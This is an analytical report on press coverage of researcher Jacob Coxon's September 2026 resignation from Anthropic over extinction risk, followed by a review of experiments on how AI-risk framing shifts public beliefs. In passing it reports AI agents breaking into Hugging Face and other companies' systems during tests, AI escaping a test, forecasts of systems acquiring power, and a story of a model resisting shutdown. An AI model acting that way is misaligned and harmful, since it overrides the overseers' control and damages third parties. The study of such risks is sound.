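| 8:04 p.m. | Coxon publishes a thread of seven posts on X |
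| 9:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorses the warning |
| 9 September | Bernie Sanders cites Coxon in support of his bill to ban superintelligence; NBC, CNN and Fox News interview Coxon |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development |
| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees with Coxon |
| 14 September | David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, tells CBS News that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" |
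| 24 September | The journalist Karl Bode blames the press |

In the thread, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". In his most quoted line, he said AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

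Coxon's later posts explained why Anthropic's staff carried on. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes his view that they understand the danger but think "no one else will act responsibly", so they must get there first. Coxon was hopeful about an agreement between American laboratories but not about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translated all seven posts. Its headline calls the thread a blood-curdling confession. In the last post, Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

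The thread performed all four of Entman's framing functions. The problem was AI that nobody could control, the cause was a race, the moral judgement was that companies were gambling with other people's lives, and the remedy was an agreement to slow down. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question of what to do, but he had offered a remedy, though a vague one.

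Coxon also tried to preempt a rival explanation by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." News outlets on the left and right reprinted the sentence, so many readers saw the marketing claim and his denial together.

In the Wall Street Journal's interview, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Coxon said things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest but had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He thought it "kind of insane" that the work was happening on engineers' MacBooks in San Francisco instead of in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project.

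### What he claimed and what the headlines said

Coxon himself made the most important qualification the next day when, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, he told NBC that current models posed no significant risk. On CNN he said the worst they could do was hack something, because they were not intelligent enough to outwit people on the scale extinction would require. His concern was with models about a year away, though he said it might be six months or two or three years. Hubinger also wrote, in a second message, that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI could improve itself, a process he said was going faster than expected.

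Few headlines included this. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job* went on to say that AI "could kill us all", which kept the possibility but left out the date and the kind of AI Coxon meant. The headline in India's Open Magazine, *‘AI could kill us all’*, did much the same, but the article explained that he was not talking about today's chatbots. The Washington Times (2026) began its report by saying that the technology "has the capacity to engineer a doomsday", which is close to the opposite of what he told NBC.

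Insider.gr ran the most extreme headline, *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* ("AI will kill all humans"). The headline appears in quotation marks, although both Coxon and Hubinger said "could" in the article.

*Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), published by the left-wing British site Novara Media, made a smaller change, to the date. Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", which was roughly four years away. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, when he put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Combining Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date would give a much more alarming forecast than Hubinger had made.

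Headlines did not closely follow an outlet's politics. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, used nearly the same words for the conservative Daily Wire as Williamson did for Novara. Nor did an article's text determine its headline. Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report appeared in Fortune with "gambling with lives" and "destroy humanity" in its web address. PBS ran the same report as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which a reader could take to be about lost jobs.

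Coxon did think, as the headlines suggested, that AI might soon kill everyone. But the headlines mostly left out that the danger depended on a step that had not happened yet, which is also the step that sceptics dispute.

### A disclosure or a forecast?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a "whistleblower", which usually means someone who reveals an organisation's concealed wrongdoing. But in the same article he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because companies under pressure "have to cut corners". The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of his interview with TIME, reports that no single breakthrough made him leave. According to Amuse on X, he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners.

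On the All-In podcast, Sacks asked what Coxon had brought forward. Amuse on X built on this, arguing that the press treated Coxon's claims as a disclosure when he had only a forecast, with no memo or hidden incident. This is a fair description of what Coxon said about Anthropic's conduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, made a similar point without the hostility. She wrote that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake.

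Coxon made one factual claim that reporters could check, which was that people building AI believed it might kill everyone. Hubinger said that he and his colleagues believed this. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed and said that more senior people tended to be more worried, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic a celý obor AI* (2026). Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These replies confirm that some senior staff hold the belief, but not that it is true or that executives are more frightened in private than in public, which Open Magazine thought impossible to verify.

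The belief was also already public. In 2023, Hinton had put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described Coxon's message as "not-at-all breaking news". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) better explains why his message still counted as news, reporting that millions of people had just discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

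### Was it a campaign?

Sceptics who thought Coxon's message was publicity asked how well he knew Anthropic and who had helped him.

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months. Jordan Schachtel, the commentator who also accused TIME of hiding its links to Tarbell, said it was fewer than two. He relied on a photograph of Coxon that he traced to a conference on 8 July, which is weaker evidence than a contract would be. Townhall (2026) adopted the shorter figure. The paddo post says both that Coxon stayed four months and that he joined in July, which would make it about two.

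By either figure, Coxon spent nearly all of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. The headlines focused on Anthropic, the company he had just left. Calling him an Anthropic researcher was correct, but it suggested that his experience was mainly of Anthropic. He wrote in the thread that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, and he based that criticism on much longer experience than his remarks about Anthropic.

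His short stay also weakens the idea that he was promoting Anthropic before its planned stock market listing. Staff must stay six months before they own their shares, so he left with none. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns part of OpenAI, but the temporary ban he suggested would probably reduce the value of that stake.

Some coordination took place, as Coxon himself described. Infobae reports that he told CNN he had drafted the thread in a Google document with a friend and asked other friends to repost it so that it might go a little viral. He had also briefed the Wall Street Journal in advance. The Journal's article appeared 18 minutes before the thread, which looks like a slightly mistimed embargo, a common arrangement in which a reporter gets news early and agrees to hold it until a set time.

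Critics suspected much more. Three advocates of AI regulation shared the thread within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. An employee of Coefficient Giving, one of Dustin Moskovitz's foundations, was the 14th person to share it. Townhall reported that another Moskovitz foundation had given Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. Amuse on X added that in 2025 a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn had recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's organisation.

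These connections show that Coxon belonged to a small community where people know each other and a few donors fund a great deal, but not that anyone paid for his resignation or planned it for him. His request to friends could explain how an account with hardly any followers attracted three well-known advocates within 15 minutes, which would be unlikely by chance. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon replied, "Not at all." That is hard to reconcile with a co-drafted thread, unless he thought the question was about organisations, not friends.

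Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Amuse on X, which otherwise sides with Sacks, said the scholarship could not prove this allegation. Sacks had meant to question Coxon on his podcast, but Coxon cancelled that morning. Messages between Coxon, the advocates and the newspaper would show how far the planning went.

### Amodei agrees, and Sacks objects

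In its first statement, Anthropic told CNN that it had always been open about AI's benefits and risks, and that the world would gain from a legal and verifiable way for companies to set the pace together. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei agreed that there was a problem but described its cause and remedy differently. NewsBricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down* reports him saying that Coxon had criticised the direction of the industry, not Anthropic specifically. This was generous to Anthropic, since Coxon's first post named the company and said it was not acting responsibly, but it had some basis, because Coxon had also said on television that he believed Amodei was acting on principle. paddo points out that Amodei's essay of 12 September said that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical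 progress". Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on that kind of progress.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's position. By the weekend, the heads of the companies in the story were among those calling for caution, so a reporter who wanted an opposing view had to get it from someone else.

"If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks told CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He said that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or let someone else run the company. Safety campaigners have asked for such an explanation for years, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Sacks also said that China would race ahead if America paused all development, so he was asking one worried executive to leave rather than the industry to stop. A less worried successor would not make the technology easier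 to control.

Asianet Newsable calls Sacks a former adviser, while other outlets call him a current one, so it is unclear how far he spoke for the White House. Trump, too, wanted companies to carry on and said the industry already had enough regulation.

Politicians who wanted regulation used the resignation just as readily. Sanders had announced his bill with Representative Greg Casar five days before the thread, and he cited Coxon within 15 hours of it. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, followed 42 minutes later. Amuse on X comments that the remedy already existed and had lacked only a witness. Concern extended beyond the left. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the billionaire investor Bill Ackman found Coxon's post worrying, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı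 uyandırdı* (2026).

The resignation divided the right more than the left. Two days after Cruz's party colleagues began to respond, conservative and sceptical outlets were arguing that the alarm was the problem. The Daily Wire (2026) called the alarm "AI hysteria", though it had also published Harding's straightforward report. The British site UnHerd (2026) listed the plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs that humanity had survived, and doubted that a superintelligence would do worse. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to cite it if one of those threats had killed everyone.

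### A diversion, or a failure of journalism?

The distraction claim also returned quickly. *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, contrasted the apocalypse people were debating with a slower, "low-intensity" extinction that it said had already begun.

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, combined this complaint with the marketing claim and blamed reporters for both. He argued that doomsday talk lets companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competition, and distracts from corruption and the collapse of regulation. He mainly criticized the press, which he thought liked the story because it brought clicks without challenging anyone powerful. He accused The New York Times of presenting Coxon as a brave "rebellion" that would "change everything".

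Bode has a point that the coverage was out of proportion. A forecast by a researcher with a few months at Anthropic filled the news for two weeks, and Congress passed nothing as a result. But Bode misdescribes Coxon's claim. He writes that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient" and was casually contemplating killing everyone. Coxon's thread was about systems that people might build soon and did not mention sentience, and within a day he said that current models were not a significant risk. Readers would learn more about what Coxon thought from the coverage Bode calls lazy than from Bode's article.

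Reporters questioned the researcher as well as reporting his claims. Axios asked about his shares, WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, and Baier asked who had helped him. His critics took much of their evidence from the answers. A fairer criticism is that "could kill us all" was in the first headline, while the answers came out over several days, and many people who saw the headline will not have seen them.

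Bode's best evidence that Coxon was a poor guide came from a later Fox News interview, in which Coxon said Trump might make a good deal with China and agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". The remarks show that Coxon is willing to please a president whose help he wants, or that he is wrong about the climate, but neither is much evidence about whether companies are racing to build AI that improves itself.

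### Why did this resignation spread?

Other people had left for similar reasons. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the audience for Coxon's resignation with those for two earlier ones. Understanding AI mentioned William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who explained his departure to a Senate committee.

| Who left | Best-known words | Where | Views on X |
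|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Post on X | 6.1 million |
| William Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | "I lost faith" that OpenAI would decide responsibly | Senate testimony | Not a post |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | Letter on X | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Newspaper interview and thread on X | Over 170 million in about a week |

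X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can add several views. Lichtenberg therefore mistakes views for accounts when he writes that "over 100 million accounts" were showing that the public was ready for the subject. Still, the differences are far too large to be explained by how views are counted.

In his WIRED interview, Coxon himself pointed to timing. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests. Sharma and Saunders had no such incidents to point to. People who had just read about AI breaking out of a test needed less persuading that AI might escape control.

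The incidents cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Lichtenberg counts a July open letter responding to them among the warnings that had less effect. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the letter, which asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic. The letter had far more senior support than Coxon did, but it lacked a central character and a sentence as blunt as his.

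The wording probably did matter. Sharma's letter covered a "whole series of interconnected crises", from bioterrorism to chatbots that flatter their users, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called it "cryptic". Saunders's complaint about "responsible decisions" could have been about almost any company. Coxon was more specific, naming two companies, a danger and a date. But blunt warnings had failed before, as when the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die.

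Coxon's sacrifice helped make his warning believable. Amrith Ramkumar, who wrote the Wall Street Journal's exclusive, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that the warning drew attention because Coxon was quitting the whole industry and "no longer has skin in the game". But Leike and Sharma had also given up good jobs, so this distinguishes him less than Ramkumar suggests.

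Through the exclusive, a respected newspaper described Coxon's views before anyone else could define them. He might not have had that advantage if reporters had found the thread on their own. The exclusive may explain why so many outlets covered him the next morning. It is a weaker explanation for the 170 million views on X, since newspapers publish exclusives every day and very few reach that many.

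The support of his colleagues was more unusual. The paddo post argues that earlier resignations met with silence from inside the companies, whereas this time "the building answered". Ramkumar made the same observation. But paddo overstates this support by including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among those who confirmed Coxon's account. Pachocki had called for "extreme caution" in a blog post the Sunday before, and the Wall Street Journal quoted it in the exclusive published before the thread. Hubinger's endorsement was a response to the thread, 83 minutes later. Without the number of views at 9:27 p.m., it is unclear whether his endorsement caused the thread to spread or he replied because it was already spreading.

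Other news also helped Coxon. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills may be more inclined to believe the worst about the companies that want to build it, even if they don't fear extinction. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which made the word "superhuman" much easier to take seriously. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* called the coincidence symbolic.

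Luck may account for a good deal of the remaining difference. Lichtenberg refers to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more they encounter it, and so more people repeat it. A post whose viewers are a tenth more likely to share it can reach ten times as many people. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 people see a post at first. If every 1,000 viewers bring in another 900 by sharing it, the total settles at 1 million. If they bring in 990, it settles at 10 million. If they bring in 1,100, the audience grows until there are no new people to reach.

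The incidents, the plain wording and Hubinger's reply each probably made people a little more likely to share Coxon's message. Small advantages multiply as people reshare a message, so Coxon's could get 28 times the views of Leike's without being 28 times as convincing. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that a warning is true or false.

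### What lasted into October and November

Some campaigners thought the attention would change policy. On 14 September Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told supporters on LessWrong that this was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of". But the newsletter Understanding AI expected no AI law before the new year, as the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess. It did note that some company leaders seemed willing to slow down voluntarily.

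The argument about the pace of AI development continued after the argument about Coxon ended. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This was a small exception to Bode's September claim that nobody was actually slowing down. In December, forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

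The suspicious accounts also persisted. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Ramkumar had attributed the same charge to Sacks the day after Coxon resigned. Amuse on X's November article about Nvidia made the funding argument again, this time about Tarbell's reporters instead of the advocates who had shared Coxon's thread. The White House still described a race with China, but now officially called the technology "super intelligence".

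A few articles can show that an account survived, but finding out how common it was would take a count like the one Allaham and colleagues made for earlier years. Who spoke for the warning had clearly changed by November. In September it came from a former Anthropic employee who thought that no private company should be making these decisions and that a temporary ban might be necessary. Two months later its most prominent advocate was Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted to keep building under new rules.

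## Does framing change what people believe about AI risk?

Experiments suggest that a short warning makes people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, without making them care less about other harms. Researchers know much less about whether the change lasts or leads anyone to act. In these experiments, they show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare the answers, so a difference too large to be chance should come from the messages. Jacob Coxon's warning had more than 170 million views on X, but view counts don't measure whether people changed their minds.

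### Do extinction stories make readers care less about present harms?

The largest experiments tested the distraction claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited about 10,800 people for three online studies between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

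Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not style. All participants then rated possible effects of AI. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

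| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they happen | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

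Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard that allows for this. Only three results in the table met the stricter standard: both figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them.

The extinction headlines therefore changed beliefs about extinction slightly. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stayed where they were. On a ten-point version of the same question in the third study, the effect was too weak to meet the stricter standard. Beliefs about AI's capability to cause present harms also rose a little, if they changed at all, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

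The −0.42 in the second study is the result that best supports the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, as one might expect if losing a job seems minor compared with extinction. The result narrowly missed the stricter standard, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. In the larger third study, the figure was slightly positive, and a rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The fall in the second study was probably due to chance, but the two studies differed. Half of the second sample was British, and its members rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while people in the third study rated them all.

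In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because extinction would include the loss of every job. Perhaps they couldn't take extinction seriously enough to rate it, or had already given job losses the top rating and could go no higher.

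Describing the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But on X she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomed the finding, called that phrase obnoxious, but reasoned that a researcher who used it was unlikely to be biased towards a result that helps people who warn of extinction.

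### Can the distraction claim survive the experiments?

The experiments tested what individuals believed after a few minutes of reading. Timnit Gebru and other critics mainly object to how companies and governments use the subject. News space is also limited, so coverage of one danger can displace coverage of another even when readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

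Coxon's resignation offers a way to test whether coverage of extinction risk takes news space from present harms. Researchers could count articles about wrongful arrests or chatbots and suicide in the four weeks before 8 September 2026 and the four weeks after. They would need the number of articles as well as the share. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles about present harms among 100 on AI, and then 20 among 150 because it has added 50 about extinction. The share falls from 20 to 13 percent, although the newspaper published as many articles about present harms as before. If the number fell from 20 to 12, that would support the distraction claim. Researchers could also count questions at congressional hearings, where time is limited. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that extinction warnings don't distract readers from present harms, but there is little evidence on whether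 they distract newsrooms or legislatures.

### Which messages make people want to act?

Campaigns need people to act as well as believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

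A message scores zero under this method if people pick it as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms close to people's lives.

The ranking doesn't show how well any message works, because the test had no control group that read no message. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 of 100 people to sign a petition, a message about extinction would rank below it whether it would persuade 25 people or none. The test also measured only what people said would move them, and nobody had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, since many thought retraining was their own responsibility. This weakens the case for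 trying to mobilise people through fear of unemployment.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme averaged about zero. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's score just as much.

Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their summary that existential risk is the weakest theme "across all demographics". In their detailed results, it ranks last or second to last for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal for better public communication about AI safety, repeats the overstated claim, though it also describes the study as a single report arguing for one strategy.

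The researchers have a stake in that strategy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write openly as members of a movement that wants public pressure for stricter rules, and say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act. Their result is more believable because it goes against the message that persuaded them. But it also supports a case they had already built from psychology, that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Like the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, which advertised on immigration and the economy, they hope to get the AI policy they want by starting with what voters already care about.

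Events may also change which messages work. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they heard it. In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard about before their session. The warning of future dangers had seemed like conjecture in July, but in August it no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering, and many participants were horrified.

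Engagious does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script at the same time, replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Any of these changes could have helped. The August script still covered jobs, children and privacy before catastrophe, so Engagious and Trippenbach agree on where to begin but disagree on whether the argument can then move on to extinction.

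### The Harvard talk: from 50 to 70 percent

Kestin and Soares reported the most striking change in any of these tests. At their Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent in about an hour. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

The average is a fairer summary here than the median, which jumped because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. The researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so when the middle person's answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. In a hypothetical group of five people who answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, the median is 50 and the average is 54. If one of them moves from 50 to 70, the median rises to 70 but the average rises only to 58.

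The 70 percent figure does not represent opinion at Harvard, because the respondents chose to attend a talk advertised mainly to its arts and sciences faculty and a bookshop's mailing list. Their median answer before the talk was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question also assumed that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. Self-selection could have exaggerated the change too, because people who would have found the argument ridiculous were more likely to stay at home.

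Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, which could also have skewed the comparison. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how much he persuaded the whole audience.

Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of spending an hour on the subject. The organisers could have randomly sent half the audience to a talk on AI that didn't mention extinction. If that group's average had risen by two points, the argument about extinction would account for about four of the six points. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier test with American and Dutch participants, had the same weakness, since everyone received the same material. Hoes and Gilardi found much smaller effects, and their evidence is better because their study included a group that read nothing.

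### Do words, victims and speakers matter?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-sounding words, such as "resisted" in the invented shutdown story, affect readers. The researchers gave 718 Americans articles about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots, written with or without human terms for the software. The version with human terms said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

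The human terms made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and was unclear on the other. A sub-editor who changes "resisted" to "altered" may make a story more accurate without changing what readers conclude from it. But the participants read the articles only once, so the study can't test Entman's concern about loaded terms that become standard.

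Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the answers are if opinions changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

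The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because the questions before and after the reading were different and some of the fall could come from harder questions. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so the finding that people had a lower opinion of AI in general after reading about doomsday is sounder. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed beliefs about loss of control, which are the closest to the extinction argument.

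Stories about individual people seem to raise more concern about AI risks than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They read short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave figures for the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid. Drew Spartz may have benefited from the same effect when he put "murder" in the title of his video.

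People who warn of extinction are at a disadvantage because it has no victims to interview. Fiction can partly make up for this, since the most compelling story in Ward's experiment was an invented one about a person killed by an AI-designed nerve agent. One reader of the results replied that concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true. The experiment did not measure understanding, so it can't show whether the vivid stories left people better informed or only more worried.

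There seems to be no published experiment on the effect of calling someone a "doomer". *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label turns a conclusion from evidence into part of a person's identity, which makes it harder to discuss. That is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by showing everyone the same warning, attributing it at random to a "doomer", an "AI safety researcher" or a "former Anthropic employee", and asking readers how likely it is to be true. The closest evidence is Engagious's July script, in which the executives' names helped with liberals but not with conservatives. This suggests that a label's effect would depend on the reader.

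### What happens when someone answers back, or time passes?

Most of these tests gave people only one side of the argument. Chong and Druckman found that strong opposing frames on other subjects roughly cancelled out, but hardly anyone has tested whether the same is true for AI. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script against its own. Participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules and wrote both scripts, and Build American AI would probably write a more persuasive opposing one.

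A fair test needs four groups: one reads the warning, one reads the reply, one reads both and one reads neither. Suppose 20 percent of those who read neither think extinction is a serious possibility, compared with 30 percent of those who read only the warning and 22 percent of those who read both. An experiment without the reply would show the warning raising that share by ten points, but the increase is only two points among people who also read the reply.

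Timing is probably an even larger problem, because Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all asked their questions soon after people had read or heard the message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests how such effects may fade, though it isn't specifically about AI risk. In its first two studies, expert human persuaders shifted attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in a written conversation, and an AI shifted them by 12.9. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human experts' to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

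If the effect of extinction headlines faded as fast as that of the human experts' arguments, the 0.28 rise that Hoes and Gilardi found would shrink to about 0.02 by the following year. The effect of a few headlines might fade even faster than that of a conversation. But people see the same subject in the news repeatedly, and none of these experiments measured the effect of a year of coverage.

### Which beliefs can a message move?

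| Belief | Has a message moved it? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes, slightly | Good: large randomised experiments |
| How probable a catastrophe is | Probably, among newcomers | Weak: mostly before-and-after surveys |
| How high a priority it should be | A little, in an audience that already agreed | Weak: one event |
| What governments should do | Sometimes, usually by a small amount | Mixed |

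Hoes and Gilardi's result belongs mainly in the top row, although their question about capability covered both whether AI would cause something and whether it could. These are different because someone can learn from a headline that AI might be able to cause extinction and still think it very unlikely. They also suspected that the question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in later studies.

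People who know the subject seem least likely to change their probability estimates. The self-described experts at Harvard barely changed theirs. One reason may be that experts disagree about basic questions, which a short message is unlikely to settle. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, respondents were asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One replied that people wrongly rule it out, while another wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

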